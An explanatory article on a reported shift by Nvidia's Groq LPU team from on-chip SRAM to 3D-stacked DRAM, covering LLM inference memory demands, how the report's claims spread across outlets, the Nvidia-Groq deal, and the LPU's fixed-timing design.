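# Groq's reported move from SRAM to 3D-stacked DRAM in its next AI chips

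## How language models are run, and what memory has to do with it

Groq's language processing unit (LPU) is a chip for running trained language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. Nvidia now develops and sells it. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay Groq $20 billion to license its technology and hire most of its team. *Nvidia*, an article by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the deal as almost an acquisition. The current LPU holds a model's data in SRAM, a very fast memory that takes up a lot of silicon. According to a Korean press report of October 2026, the next generation will use vertically stacked DRAM, which is slower but far denser. The effect of this change would depend on how a language model uses memory while it runs.

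### Weights and layers

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Most of the computation is multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same while the model runs and are the same for every user.

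A model's weights take up memory equal to their number times the bytes per weight. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) calculates that the 175 billion weights of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, take up 350 GB at two bytes each. Many newer models use smaller number formats. The model card for Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, lists 2.8 trillion weights in a four-bit format. If all of them took half a byte, they would fill about 1.4 TB.

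Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of many blocks with the same structure. Each block has an attention layer, which lets the computation for one token use information from earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward layer, which transforms each token's numbers separately. In a conventional model, the feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the weights.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

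A language model runs in two phases that place very different demands on the hardware. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel. It can fetch a block of weights from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens, so prefill speed is limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic.

Decode is the phase in which the model produces its answer, one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip can't work on them in parallel. It has to fetch the weights again for every new token. With a single user, it does one multiplication and one addition with each weight, which is two operations per byte fetched if each weight takes up one byte. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a modelling study by Nvidia researchers, uses as its baseline a chip that can do 2.25 quadrillion operations a second and read 4 TB a second from memory.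 Such a chip could do about 560 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so decode for one user would use less than half a percent of its arithmetic capacity.

Serving several users together helps, because the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them. But with 32 users, Davies and colleagues calculate about 42 operations per byte for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, and about 90 for DeepSeek-V3, both still far below 560.

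The weights are not all that the chip has to read. Attention works by comparing the newest token with every earlier one, and for this the model computes two lists of numbers per token in every layer, a key and a value. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the KV cache. Its size in bytes is

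$$2 \times L \times h \times d \times n \times b$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $h$ the number of key-value heads (attention runs several times side by side in each layer, and each such head keeps its own keys and values), $d$ the length of one key or value, $n$ the number of tokens and $b$ the bytes per number. The 2 at the front is there because each token has both a key and a value.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads, and each key or value is a vector of 128 numbers stored at two bytes per number. Each token therefore adds about 328 KB to the KV cache. A conversation of 4K tokens needs about 1.3 GB, and one of 128K tokens needs 42.9 GB, almost a third of the 140 GB that the weights occupy. Users can share the same copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own KV cache.

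Published memory figures for the same model can differ by a factor of two depending on how many bytes each number takes. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives 500 KB per token for Llama 3.1 405B. Davies and colleagues give 15.75 GB for a 64,000-token conversation on that model, or about half as much per token. The formula gives the larger figure with two-byte numbers and the smaller one with one-byte numbers. At the smaller figure, 32 such conversations take 504 GB, more than the model itself.

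Model designers have worked to shrink this cache. Llama 3 70B keeps only 8 key-value heads because groups of attention heads share them. GPT-3 has no such sharing, and Patel and Singh calculate that its cache would reach 618 GB at 128,000 tokens, a length it never supported. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that compressing the stored entries cut the cache of DeepSeek's largest model to 10% of its predecessor's at a million tokens. Meanwhile, growing usage has increased the memory needed. The Korean memory maker SK hynix estimated that 1,000 AI agents running at once with 32,000 tokens each would need about 10.5 TB, according to *SK하이닉스, '계산하는 HBM' 꺼냈다…AI 추론 성능 최대 5.15배* (권, 2026). That is 328 KB per token, the same as for Llama 3 70B, so a model with a compressed cache would need much less.

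### Models that use part of their weights

Many of the largest models are now mixture-of-experts models. Instead of one big feed-forward network, each layer has many smaller ones, called experts, and a small router that picks only a few of them to process each token.

Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, an early open example, has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that the attention layers hold about 5 billion weights and each of the eight sets of experts about 5.25 billion, for a total of 47 billion. Each token passes through the attention layers and two sets of experts, or about 15 billion weights on these rounded numbers; the official figure is 13 billion. Current models are much sparser. Kimi K3 picks 16 of 896 experts and uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights per token, just under 4%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49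 billion of 1.6 trillion, about 3%.

Using only some of the experts for each token reduces the arithmetic and the amount of data read from memory, but not the space the model takes up. The router chooses again for every token in every layer and may pick any expert, so all of them have to stay in memory. A mixture-of-experts model therefore needs a memory that is large compared with the amount it reads for any one token. Part of the reduction in reading also disappears when many users share the machine, because their tokens go to different experts and the chips have to fetch more experts at each step.

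### How fast one user can get tokens

Three properties of a memory matter here. Capacity is how much data it holds. Bandwidth is how much data it delivers per second once the data is flowing. Latency is how long a single request takes to complete. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives rough figures showing that these properties vary quite independently. In the table, HBM is the stacked memory beside an AI processor, DDR5 is a server's ordinary main memory, and the last column is bandwidth divided by capacity.

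| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Read latency | Full reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 10–100 ns | 34 |
| One DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 10–100 ns | 0.8 |
| One flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | tens of thousands of ns | 0.001 |

The HBM stack and the DDR5 module hold similar amounts and respond about equally fast, yet one delivers 32 times as much data per second. For decode, that difference is most of the story. The chip has to read a certain number of bytes to produce a token, and it can't finish before those bytes have arrived:

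$$\text{tokens per second for one user} \le \frac{\text{bandwidth in use}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

At a forum in Seoul in August 2026, Joo Young-pyo, SK hynix's vice president for system architecture, gave the example of a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model of GPT-4's class. As 최 (2026) reported in *"에이전트 AI 시대, 메모리가 성능 가른다"…SK하이닉스 '3D 적층' 해법 제시*, the model's weights take up 3.5 TB, and producing 20 tokens a second requires reading 4.4 TB a second. That is 220 GB per token, about a sixteenth of the weights. Reading all the weights for every token would require 70 TB/s at the same 20 tokens a second.

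The example is hypothetical and does not describe GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has never disclosed. At two bytes per weight, 3.5 TB corresponds to 1.75 trillion weights, close to the 1.8 trillion that unconfirmed reports give for GPT-4. Two bytes per weight is a lot by present standards. Kimi K3 has more than 1.75 trillion weights, but at half a byte each, generating a token would require reading only about 52 GB. At 4.4 TB/s, that would allow roughly 85 tokens a second.

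The 4.4 TB/s also covers only the weights, which the slides Joo showed in November made explicit, according to *SK하이닉스 주영표 "AI 시스템 한가운데 메모리를…인텔과 긴밀히 협력"* (권, 2026). Reading the KV cache takes additional bandwidth. For Llama 3 70B in a conversation of 128,000 tokens, the chip reads 140 GB of weights and 43 GB of cache per token, so its maximum token rate is about a quarter lower than if it read only the weights.

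In the SK hynix example, holding 3.5 TB takes 73 HBM stacks of the kind in the table, although three stacks have enough bandwidth for 20 tokens a second. At that speed, capacity determines the number of stacks, and the spare bandwidth can serve other users. But Joo also said that coding agents may need hundreds or thousands of tokens a second. At 1,000 tokens a second, this model would have to read 220 TB/s, which takes 134 stacks, so bandwidth would determine the number instead. This assumes that all the stacks deliver data at once. If the chosen experts are in only a few stacks, the others add no bandwidth for that user's token, which is why the rule counts only the bandwidth in use.

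Sharing a machine among users raises its total output but lowers what each user gets. In the model of Davies and colleagues, eight baseline chips with 96 GB each produce 86 tokens a second for a single user of Llama 3.1 405B in a short conversation. When other users' KV caches fill the memory, the chips produce about 17,000 tokens a second in total, but each user gets only 43. The rate per user falls because each chip must read all 96 GB for each round of tokens, and at 4 TB/s it can do that about 42 times a second.

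The rule gives a ceiling that real systems stay below. Davies and colleagues take the time for memory reads or for arithmetic, whichever is longer, and add the delays that arise when chips wait for one another. With Llama 3.1 405B spread over 128 chips, the memory reads for one token take about 0.7 milliseconds. The chips also have to combine their results three times in each of 126 layers, at an assumed 1.5 microseconds each time, which adds almost 0.6 milliseconds. The result is 776 tokens a second, compared with nearly 1,400 if memory reads were the only limit.

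Davies and colleagues leave the memory's own latency out of that sum because they assume the chip can request data early enough to have it ready in time. That is reasonable for weights, since the order in which the chip needs them is mostly predictable.

Speculative decoding can get more than one token out of each pass through the weights. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single step. Patel and colleagues put the usual yield at 1.5 to 2 tokens per step. The bandwidth ceiling then applies to steps instead of tokens, but the argument is otherwise unchanged.

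### Why SRAM is fast and DRAM is dense

SRAM and DRAM store a bit differently. The usual SRAM cell has six transistors. Four form two inverters, circuits whose output is the opposite of their input. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so they hold each other's outputs at opposite values, one high and one low. IEEE's *Sram Cells* describes this as a stable loop. The loop holds its state as long as the power is on. The other two transistors are switches that connect the cell to a pair of wires, the bit lines, when the chip reads or writes it.

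A DRAM cell has one transistor and one capacitor, which can hold a small electric charge. The cell stores a bit by leaving the capacitor either charged or empty. The transistor is the switch that connects the capacitor to its bit line.

The difference in speed comes from how each memory is read. An SRAM cell has powered transistors that drive the bit lines toward the stored value, and the read leaves the cell unchanged. A DRAM cell has only the small charge on its capacitor, which flows onto the bit line during a read. That line is long and has high capacitance, so its voltage barely changes, and a sense amplifier has to detect the change and amplify it to a full signal. The read also drains the capacitor, so the amplifier must restore its charge. According to *Autoformalizing Memory Specifications with Agents* (2026), this sensing is one of the main contributors to DRAM's latency and energy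 use.

DRAM also accesses its cells a whole row at a time. Opening a row copies its contents into the sense amplifiers, which makes further reads from that row quick. A bank is a block of cells that share these amplifiers. To read a different row in the same bank, the chip must first close the open row and then open the new one, so the time a read takes depends on which read came before it.

A DRAM cell takes up less room than an SRAM cell because it has one transistor instead of six, and manufacturers make its capacitor tall and narrow so that it covers little area. An industry newsletter, *SRAM vs DRAM scaling compared*, puts DRAM's area per bit at about a tenth of SRAM's over the last couple of decades. *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) calls it impractical to integrate these tall capacitors with high-performance logic. DRAM is therefore normally put on separate chips, and data has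 to travel between them and the processor.

The charge in a DRAM capacitor also leaks away, so the memory must regularly read every row and write it back, a process called refresh. *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) gives the usual refresh interval as 64 or 32 milliseconds up to 85 °C, and half that between 85 and 95 °C, because a hotter cell loses its charge sooner. A bank can't serve requests while it is refreshing, which causes pauses that SRAM doesn't have.

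### How a GPU and its memory fit together

A graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual chip for running large models, has some SRAM on board for data it is about to use. The weights and the KV cache are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips with vertical connections running through them. The GPU and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a base that carries the fine wiring between them.

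HBM gets its bandwidth from the number of those wires. Ma and Patterson list 2,048 data pins for a stack of HBM4, the 2026 generation, at 8 gigabits per second each, which comes to 2,048 GB/s. Eight such stacks around one GPU would deliver about 16 TB/s. All of that data has to enter through the edges of the processor, where space is limited. Doubling the width and height of a chip gives it four times the area for arithmetic, but only twice the edge for memory connections.

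In decode, a GPU moves every weight it uses from a DRAM stack, across the interposer and through the edge of the chip, at every step. The current LPU has no HBM and avoids this transfer by keeping weights in SRAM on the same die as the arithmetic units.

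## What was reported, about which company and which chip

The claim that the next LPU will hold its data in stacked DRAM goes back to one short article, published on 20 October 2026 in ZDNet Korea, a Korean technology news site. The reporter, 전 (2026), wrote in *그록, 차세대 칩에 'D램 3차원 적층' 도입 추진…S램 한계 넘는다* that Groq wants to build its next-generation chip with a packaging technology that stacks DRAM vertically. The headline means roughly "Groq pushes 3D DRAM stacking for its next chip, going beyond SRAM's limits".

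### The article, claim by claim

The article is inconsistent about how far along the plan is. In the headline and opening sentence, Groq is pursuing the idea (추진). In the next paragraph, 전 cites only "the semiconductor industry" and writes that Groq is reviewing it (검토 중). A few lines later the article describes 3DS as the method Groq "adopted", which would mean the company has probably begun to design around it. An unnamed source then says that Groq "plans" to use 3D packaging. The cautious reading is that engineers are working on stacked DRAM but may not have committed to it, so Groq could still drop it.

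The next claim, that the chip will use DRAM instead of the existing SRAM, probably means that DRAM would take over most of the storage, especially for the weights, while a smaller or similar amount of SRAM would stay on the die. Removing SRAM entirely is hardly possible, since even GPUs with HBM keep some on the chip. The opening paragraph is worded more carefully and describes a move away from a design centred on SRAM.

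The article says the stacking method is "known to be" 3DS, which it expands as "3D Stacked Memory". 3DS connects DRAM chips vertically through the silicon (with TSVs), as HBM does, but it keeps the ordinary DRAM interface and is designed for capacity instead of speed. "Known to be" (알려졌다) is a stock phrase in Korean news writing for information that the reporter doesn't attribute to anyone, so the article's most technical claim has no source, not even an anonymous one. It is also the most consequential claim, because memory with an ordinary DRAM interface has far less bandwidth than HBM.

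The article cites two unnamed people from the semiconductor industry. The first, whom it calls A, made the central claim, that Groq plans to introduce 3D packaging in its next chip and to stack DRAM chips, not SRAM. The second, B, said that the market as a whole wants "large chips" and that Groq "seems" to have chosen DRAM for its capacity. By "large", B presumably means large in memory, since stacking is a way to keep a chip's footprint small. B's remark is better read as an outsider's analysis than as a second confirmation, because someone who had seen the design would have little reason to say "seems".

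That leaves A as the only source for the main claim. The article gives no hint of whether A works for Nvidia, Groq, a memory maker or none of them. It also includes no comment from Nvidia or Groq, and doesn't say that either declined to comment.

The stated aim of greatly increasing capacity is also the industry's interpretation, a safe one given DRAM's density, and the article doesn't attribute it to Groq. 전 also mentions that 3D packaging can save area and improve power efficiency compared with a flat layout, but describes this as a general property of the technology and gives no estimate for this chip.

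The article doesn't include the chip's name, a date, the maker of the DRAM, the factory for the processor, or any figure for capacity or bandwidth. It also doesn't make clear where the DRAM would go. A stack bonded on top of the processor and a stack placed beside it would both count as 3D packaging, but they differ enormously in how many wires can connect the DRAM to the processor. Decode speed depends on bandwidth, so the article alone isn't enough to determine whether the new chip would be faster or slower than the current one for a single user.

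### Retellings in Chinese and Turkish

Within a day the story had spread to other languages and lost much of its caution. On 21 October, the Chinese technology site IT之家 published *消息NVIDIA下代Groq LPU芯片转向3D堆叠DRAM，放弃大SRAM方案* (2026), whose headline says the next LPU is turning to stacked DRAM and abandoning the large-SRAM design. The first word (消息) marks this as hearsay, but the headline still reports a decision that the Korean article had not established. The text below it is milder. It credits ZDNet Korea by name and says only that the chip is "expected to" use DRAM stacked with TSVs.

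快科技's *英伟达换思路！下一代Groq AI芯片放弃超大缓存* (2026) went further. The Chinese outlet's headline says that Nvidia is changing its thinking and that the next Groq chip will give up its huge cache. The article first says Groq is "actively evaluating" replacing SRAM with DRAM, then two paragraphs later says it "plans to use" 3DS, dropping the phrase "known to be". It turns the general remark about 3D packaging into a claim about this chip, which will supposedly gain a good deal in both power delivery and capacity. It also says Groq is trying to solve its capacity problem "completely" while keeping some of its speed advantage, a claim absent from the Korean text.

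This second Chinese article cites "industry insiders" and doesn't name ZDNet Korea. But the details match so closely, including the comparison between 3DS and HBM, that it almost certainly derives from the same report and isn't independent confirmation.

DonanımHaber's Turkish article *Nvidia'nın AI planları büyüyor* reported that Groq is switching to 3D DRAM. Its summary says it has "emerged" that the company will use 3D stacked DRAM for higher capacity. The article does not mention the review. The shortened name "3D DRAM" is ambiguous because the memory industry also uses it for a future kind of DRAM chip whose cells are themselves built in layers.

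The two Chinese articles are clearer than the original on one point, Nvidia's connection to the chip. Both name Nvidia in the headline, and IT之家 calls the product Nvidia's next Groq LPU, where 전 had written of Groq's next chip. Neither adds a source, so the evidence for the plan is still the Korean article and whatever else was already public.

### An earlier account with more detail

Seven months earlier, on 24 March 2026, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had already described a very similar plan for a particular chip, the LP40. They wrote that Nvidia would have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make it on a process called N3P, whereas Samsung makes the current LP30. The package would use CoWoS-R, one of TSMC's methods for connecting several chips through a shared layer of fine wiring. One of the planned innovations was DRAM, supplied by SK hynix and joined to the processor by hybrid bonding,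 in which the copper contacts of two chips fuse directly, without solder.

They described its purpose as extending on-chip memory. They said the bonded DRAM would have only slightly worse latency and bandwidth than SRAM, and much better than ordinary DRAM. This is a strong claim, given how differently SRAM and DRAM cells work, and they gave no figures for it.

| | 전, October 2026 | Patel and colleagues, March 2026 |
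|---|---|---|
| Chip | "Next-generation" chip, no name | LP40 |
| Stage | Variously under review, planned, adopted | Planned |
| New memory | Vertically stacked DRAM | Vertically stacked DRAM |
| Role of SRAM | DRAM instead of SRAM | DRAM as an extension of on-chip memory |
| Connection | 3DS, with TSVs | Hybrid bonding |
| Priority | Capacity | Capacity with little loss of speed |
| DRAM supplier | Not given | SK hynix |
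| Processor factory | Not given | TSMC, N3P process |

The accounts agree that a coming LPU will use 3D-stacked DRAM to increase capacity. Their disagreement over SRAM is probably one of wording. If the chip keeps some SRAM and adds a much larger DRAM, people in the industry could describe the DRAM as replacing SRAM, because it holds the weights, or as extending it, because SRAM is still on the die.

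The descriptions of the connection are harder to reconcile, and at most one can be right for the same chip. TSVs and hybrid bonding can be used together, since a TSV carries signals through a chip while hybrid bonding joins one chip to the next. But according to the Korean article, 3DS also keeps the ordinary DRAM interface. That defeats much of the purpose of hybrid bonding, which is to connect memory and processor through far more wires than an ordinary interface has. Memory with the ordinary interface could hardly be only "slightly" slower than SRAM.

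Most likely, someone between the design team and the printed article used "3DS" loosely. The full term could describe any stack of memory chips, and the article's definition resembles a textbook definition of the established product of that name. Nvidia may also have changed its plan after March, perhaps to something easier to manufacture, but no public evidence points to that. Where the two accounts conflict, SemiAnalysis's is more credible because it links the bonding method to a chip, a process and a supplier, and because its version makes sense for a processor sold on its speed. Its account still isn't proven, since Patel and colleagues don't name a source for the memory plan either. They refer to a data product that SemiAnalysis sells, where they say these details appeared "long ago".

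The October report adds modest support for the idea that stacked DRAM was still under consideration in the autumn, but little for any of the specifics. It would add nothing if source A had simply read SemiAnalysis, but there is some reason to doubt that. Someone repeating the March account would probably have mentioned the LP40, and a Korean news site would have had every reason to mention SK hynix, one of the country's largest companies. The omission of both suggests that the information came from a separate source, as does the odd detail about 3DS.

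Public dealings between Nvidia and SK hynix are compatible with the March account. *Nvidia and SK hynix ink multi-year memory co-development and supply agreement* (Shilov, 2026) reported in June that the two companies would develop memory together over several years. On 9 September, ZDNet Korea ran a headline about SK hynix's intention to use a foundry process, the kind used for processors, for its 3D stacked DRAM. SK hynix is therefore working on suitable technology and has a close relationship with the right customer, but it would want both for other products even without an LPU.

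As of early December 2026, none of Nvidia, Groq or SK hynix was known to have confirmed or denied the October report. Companies rarely comment on unannounced chips, so their silence is little evidence for or against it.

### The company now called Groq

Nvidia doesn't own Groq, although 전 says Nvidia "effectively acquired" it and the Turkish summary places it within Nvidia. On 24 December 2025, Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology, used to run trained models, to Nvidia. The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq may keep using the technology and license it to others. Groq said that founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and other employees would join Nvidia, while Groq would remain independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and its cloud service, GroqCloud, would continue without interruption. Nvidia also called the deal a "non-exclusive licensing agreement"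 in its financial results.

Nvidia accounted for the deal as the takeover of a working business, although it did not buy Groq's shares. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), which cites the annual report, Nvidia paid $13.0 billion at closing and owed another $4.0 billion within a year. It booked $2.5 billion of the total as developed technology and $14.4 billion, about 85%, as goodwill. Goodwill is the part of a price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. Under US accounting rules, a company records it when it takes over a business, but not when it only obtains a licence.

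According to 金融界's *Groq遭起诉* (2026), which draws on CNBC and the Financial Times, court papers divide the familiar $20 billion figure into $17 billion for all of Groq's shareholders and $3 billion in restricted Nvidia stock for the employees who moved to Nvidia. Employees normally gain full ownership of restricted stock only after a period of service. 권 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전…주주들 "수십억달러 손실*, for the Korean site iNews24, that about 150 to 200 engineers moved.

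The deal has reportedly prompted two US government investigations. Patel and colleagues wrote in March that a full acquisition would probably have failed an antitrust review, given Nvidia's market share, and that the licence also spared Nvidia a long wait for the deal to close. According to a ZDNet Korea headline the same month, the US Congress had begun investigating the deal. In September, Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the US Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The department had opened its investigation soon after the deal and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. An Nvidia spokesperson called the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed".

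The department could fine Nvidia but was unlikely to try to undo the transaction, according to the report Reuters relayed. If that is right, the investigation doesn't threaten Nvidia's access to the LPU's design or the people working on it.

In early October 2026, Joshua Rubin and Benjamin Serebrin, two engineers who had left Groq before its deal with Nvidia, sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes over how companies are run. Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* lists the defendants as Groq's directors and a former officer, although 권 also includes Nvidia. The plaintiffs allege that the board handed Groq's technology and engineers to Nvidia without a shareholder vote and without properly trying to get the best price. They say shareholders lost billions of dollars.

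According to 金融界's report on the complaint, the plaintiffs object that the $17 billion counted as taxable income for Groq because Nvidia paid for a licence instead of buying shares. They also object that the price at which some shareholders cashed out did not reflect the technology's future growth or its value in combination with Nvidia's products. Groq rejects the suit as baseless and says the agreement brought substantial value to the company, its investors and its staff. ZDNet Korea's *엔비디아가 끌어안은 그로크, 1조원 펀딩으로 ‘AI 추론 클라우드’ 가속* (2026) gives Groq's valuation at its last funding round, in September 2025, as $6.9 billion. The $17 billion deal three months later was worth about two and a half times that, but the complaint is about whether another process would have brought in more.

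The plaintiffs also call what is left of Groq a shell, which seems too strong for a company with its customers. On 22 June 2026, Groq (2026) announced $650 million of new capital for its cloud business. It said it had 13 data centres on several continents and more than five million developers as users, processed trillions of tokens each week, and aimed to reach 200 megawatts of capacity by 2027. The Next Web's *Groq’s $650M raise* reports that the investment firms Disruptive and Infinitum led the round and describes Groq as rebuilding itself around the cloud business.

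Groq invented the LPU, but it has largely stopped designing chips and is becoming a customer for LPUs instead. Downing (2026) reported in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* that Groq now plans to install Nvidia's LPX racks, which hold LP30 chips.

When 전 writes in the Korean article that "Groq" is reviewing 3D packaging, the name almost certainly means the LPU team at Nvidia, and the decision about the memory is Nvidia's. The photograph with the article shows the Groq 3 LPU, which is an Nvidia product. The independent company Groq kept its rights to the technology and could design a new chip of its own, but its founder and many of its engineers have left, its new money is for a cloud service, and it intends to buy its next hardware from Nvidia.

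### Which chip is the next one

The current chip is the LP30, which is used in Nvidia's LPX rack. The rack entered full production in August 2026, according to *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026). Nvidia confirmed that it was in production at Hot Chips, a chip industry conference, the same month, according to *Hot Chips 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The LP30 was therefore shipping or close to it by the time of the Korean article, so "next-generation" must refer to a later chip.

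Nvidia has announced two successors. The table combines Nvidia's March 2026 roadmap, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026), with manufacturing details from SemiAnalysis that the roadmap doesn't include.

| Chip | Year | Accompanying GPU | Announced change | Process, from Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP30 | 2026 | Rubin | First LPU sold by Nvidia | Samsung SF4 |
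| LP35 | 2027 | Rubin Ultra | NVFP4 number format | Samsung SF4 |
| LP40 | 2028 | Feynman | NVFP4 and NVLink | TSMC N3P |

NVFP4 is Nvidia's four-bit number format. It would let the LP35 fit up to twice as many weights into the same SRAM as an eight-bit format would. NVLink connects Nvidia's own processors to each other. In the LP40, it would replace the link Groq had developed and let the LPU communicate much more directly with Nvidia's GPUs.

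The next chip to be released is the LP35, which is a poor match for the report. Patel and colleagues call it a minor refresh of the LP30, made on the same Samsung process. It needs new manufacturing masks for the new number format, but they expected no other drastic change because Nvidia wanted it on the market quickly. Stacked DRAM would be a drastic change because the LP30 is a single die that requires no advanced packaging. Adding the memory would require a new package and a new processor layout, with contacts for the DRAM and circuits to control it.

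The schedule also makes the LP35 less likely to be the chip that would move to DRAM. The LP35 is due in 2027, so if Nvidia was still reviewing the chip's memory in October 2026, it would have little time left to redesign the processor around DRAM, test it and start volume production.

The LP40 matches the report in nearly every respect. SemiAnalysis had already named it in connection with stacked DRAM. Its move to another factory requires a new physical design anyway, so that is a natural time to change the memory too. It also fits the words "next generation" better than the LP35 does. Groq sold its first LPU, designed a second that never became a product because its links to other chips fell short of their advertised speed, and then designed a third, the LP30. The LP35 is a revision of the LP30, while the LP40 is a fourth design. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the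 roadmap, he said, "The next generation from here is Feynman", and listed the LP40 as part of it.

Part of this plan seems to predate Nvidia's involvement. Groq had already planned for TSMC to make its fourth-generation chip and for the Taiwanese design firm Alchip to do the physical design, which Nvidia later took over with its own engineers. Patel and colleagues don't make clear whether Groq had planned to use the bonded DRAM or Nvidia added it. If Groq had planned it, the idea was at least ten months old by the time of the October report, and "reviewing" might mean that Nvidia was reconsidering it.

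Nvidia has not announced stacked DRAM for the LP40. Tom's Hardware lists the chip's number format and NVLink connection among Nvidia's disclosures, but nothing about its memory. Nvidia did announce die stacking and custom HBM for the Feynman generation, but those features belong to the Feynman GPU, a different chip that will work alongside the LP40. They show that Nvidia expects to be stacking chips in volume by 2028, which makes a stacked LPU more plausible but doesn't commit Nvidia to building one.

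The report could also concern a chip after the LP40, for which Nvidia has published no plans, or a version of the LP35 that Nvidia has quietly made more ambitious since March. A chip after the LP40 would suit the word "reviewing" well, since a design for 2029 or later would still be at an early stage. But it would also mean that SemiAnalysis was wrong about the LP40, or that Nvidia had postponed the DRAM by a generation. The LP40 remains the best candidate, with 2028 as the earliest likely date for stacked DRAM in an LPU. Even for that date, a review in late 2026 would have to end fairly soon, because Nvidia must choose the memory before it can finish the rest of the chip. The memory determines where the contacts go, how much heat the package must remove and how the compiler schedules its reads.

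## The current chip and its on-chip memory

The LP30 follows a design that Groq published in 2020, when the company was not yet aiming at language models. Groq then called the chip a tensor streaming processor, and *Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated it on ResNet50, a model that classifies images. xpu.pub's *What the Heck is a Groq?* notes that former Google engineers started Groq in 2016, a year before the first paper on transformers, and that BERT, a typical language model of the early 2020s, had only 110 million weights. At one byte each, those weights would have fitted into the SRAM of a single chip, so keeping the whole model on the chip was a reasonable plan.

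### Slices and streams

Groq arranged its chip by function, putting units of the same kind into vertical columns that it calls slices. Memory slices (MEM) hold data in SRAM, and matrix units (MXM) do the large multiplications. Vector units (VXM) apply a simple operation, such as an addition, to every number in a list. Switch units (SXM) shuffle data, for example by swapping the rows and columns of a table. An ordinary many-core processor instead repeats the same core across the chip. Each core has its own memory, arithmetic units and instruction control, and a network carries data between the cores.

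Each slice is a stack of 20 tiles, and each tile handles 16 numbers, so a slice works on a list of 320 one-byte numbers. An instruction enters at the bottom tile and climbs one tile per clock cycle. Data moves sideways, one step per cycle, along 64 parallel streams, 32 in each direction. The top tile receives its instruction 19 cycles after the bottom one, so the numbers in a list are staggered to reach each tile at the same time as the instruction.

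Abts and colleagues compare this to an assembly line, using the example of adding two lists. A conventional core loads a piece of each list into its registers, adds the pieces, stores the result and repeats. On the LPU, two memory slices put the lists onto streams that lead to a vector unit, which adds them as they pass. Another memory slice picks up the result. The hardware does not keep track of where the data came from or where it should go. A value keeps moving until a unit overwrites it or it drops off the edge of the chip, so an instruction that came one cycle late would work on the wrong numbers.

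The 2020 chip multiplies matrices with four grids of 320 by 320 multipliers, which together hold 409,600 weights at a time. The memory slices can fill all four grids in less than 40 cycles, and each grid can then take in a new list of inputs every cycle. This suits image models, which apply the same weights to many parts of a picture. In decode for a single user, each weight is needed only once per token, so the chip spends most of its time refilling the grids. The speed of the SRAM therefore matters more than the number of multipliers.

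### Fixed timing

The 2020 chip has 88 memory slices with a total of 230 MB and no other level of on-chip memory. Groq left out the caches and arbiters that most processors have, so every operation takes a number of cycles that depends only on the design of the chip, a principle called fixed timing. Caches are small memories in which the hardware keeps copies of recently used data. A read is quick if the data is in the cache and slow if it isn't, and software usually can't predict which will happen. Arbiters are circuits that decide which unit goes first when two need the same connection.

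The compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions, uses this to plan the whole run in advance. Abts and colleagues give the time for an instruction, in clock cycles, as

$$T = N + d_{\text{func}} + \delta(j, i)$$

where $N$ is the number of tiles in the slice, $d_{\text{func}}$ the time the operation itself takes, and $\delta(j, i)$ the number of steps from the place where the result appears to the unit that needs it. None of these depends on what else the chip is doing. The compiler fills 144 separate instruction queues so that each instruction meets its data in the right cycle. Where a unit has to wait, the compiler inserts an instruction to do nothing for a set number of cycles, which Abts and colleagues think is probably the most common instruction of all. The queues synchronise once at the start, in 35 cycles, and after that they stay in step without further checks.

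One benefit is that Groq can calculate a model's speed without running it. After measuring ResNet50, Abts and colleagues projected the speed of two deeper versions to the exact cycle, because those versions only repeat some of its layers. The compiler can also plan power use. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), a live report from the Hot Chips conference, today's rack requests electric current from its regulators shortly before the chips need it, which reduces voltage dips by 60%. The software also spreads work over the chip to avoid hot spots.

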